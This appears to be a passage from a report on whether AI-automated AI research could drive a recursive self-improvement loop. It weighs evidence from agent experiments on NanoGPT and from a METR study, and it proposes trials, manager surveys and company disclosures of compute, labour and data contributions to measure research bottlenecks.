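The loop could stop sooner if tasks are too hard or ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. On this evidence, spending more on existing agents soon yields little further gain, although a better agent might find improvements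 they missed.

Mowshowitz gives more weight to the METR study, which found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and infers that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The finding is evidence against the claim that bottlenecks already limit Anthropic's research. It is weaker evidence about later stages, because some bottlenecks only appear once AI has taken over the easier work. In contrast, the NanoGPT result comes from one small, heavily optimised problem, where the easy improvements may run out sooner than they do in frontier research.

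### Experiments and data that would measure the missing link

The most direct experiment would randomly assign researchers AI models of different ability and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial because existing studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. That comparison measures the total effect of AI so far, but the feedback loop depends on the effect of making AI slightly better.

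A difference of one ECI point would be hard to detect, because even at the threshold it would change research effort by only about 15%. Two models five points apart would be easier to compare, because at the threshold the better one should roughly double research effort. The trial would have to assign models to whole teams rather than individuals, so that the results included delays from compute queues and slow decisions. It would also have to count useful discoveries, such as savings in training compute, instead of lines of code.

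Ho and Whitfill suggest testing whether compute is a bottleneck by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments. The largest of these tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run them.

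A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Answers of 1.26, 1.59 and 2 times as much would fit fixed weights of one third on labour and two thirds on compute. If doubling either input alone would add almost no progress, but doubling both would double it, the inputs are close to perfect complements. The answers would be opinions, with the same weaknesses as the uplift surveys, but they would at least be about the right quantity.

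Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on how much progress comes from better data. A company could train a model with each combination of old or new algorithms and old or new data, then compare the four results. If most of the gain came from filtering out poor text, which can only happen once, past growth in efficiency would be a bad guide to future growth. AI might still be able to produce better training data, such as by designing new practice problems with checkable answers.

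Companies could supply much of the remaining information from their accounts. The most useful figures would show how research spending is split between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each part has grown. These figures would improve the estimate of g_R, and therefore of r, and would give S directly. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider making companies report this split to governments and auditors. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces and for the training compute of models since 2024.

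Some of this is beginning to appear. The November report from OpenAI compares the use of agents with the cost of human labour, which is part of what S requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute. The compute figures would help most with estimating the loop if they separated compute used for experiments from compute used to run AI researchers.

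In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to a similar release from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. It is a cleaner measure of pretraining progress than benchmark scores, but it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. To turn a loss curve into a series for algorithmic efficiency, outsiders would also need to know how much compute went into each model on it.
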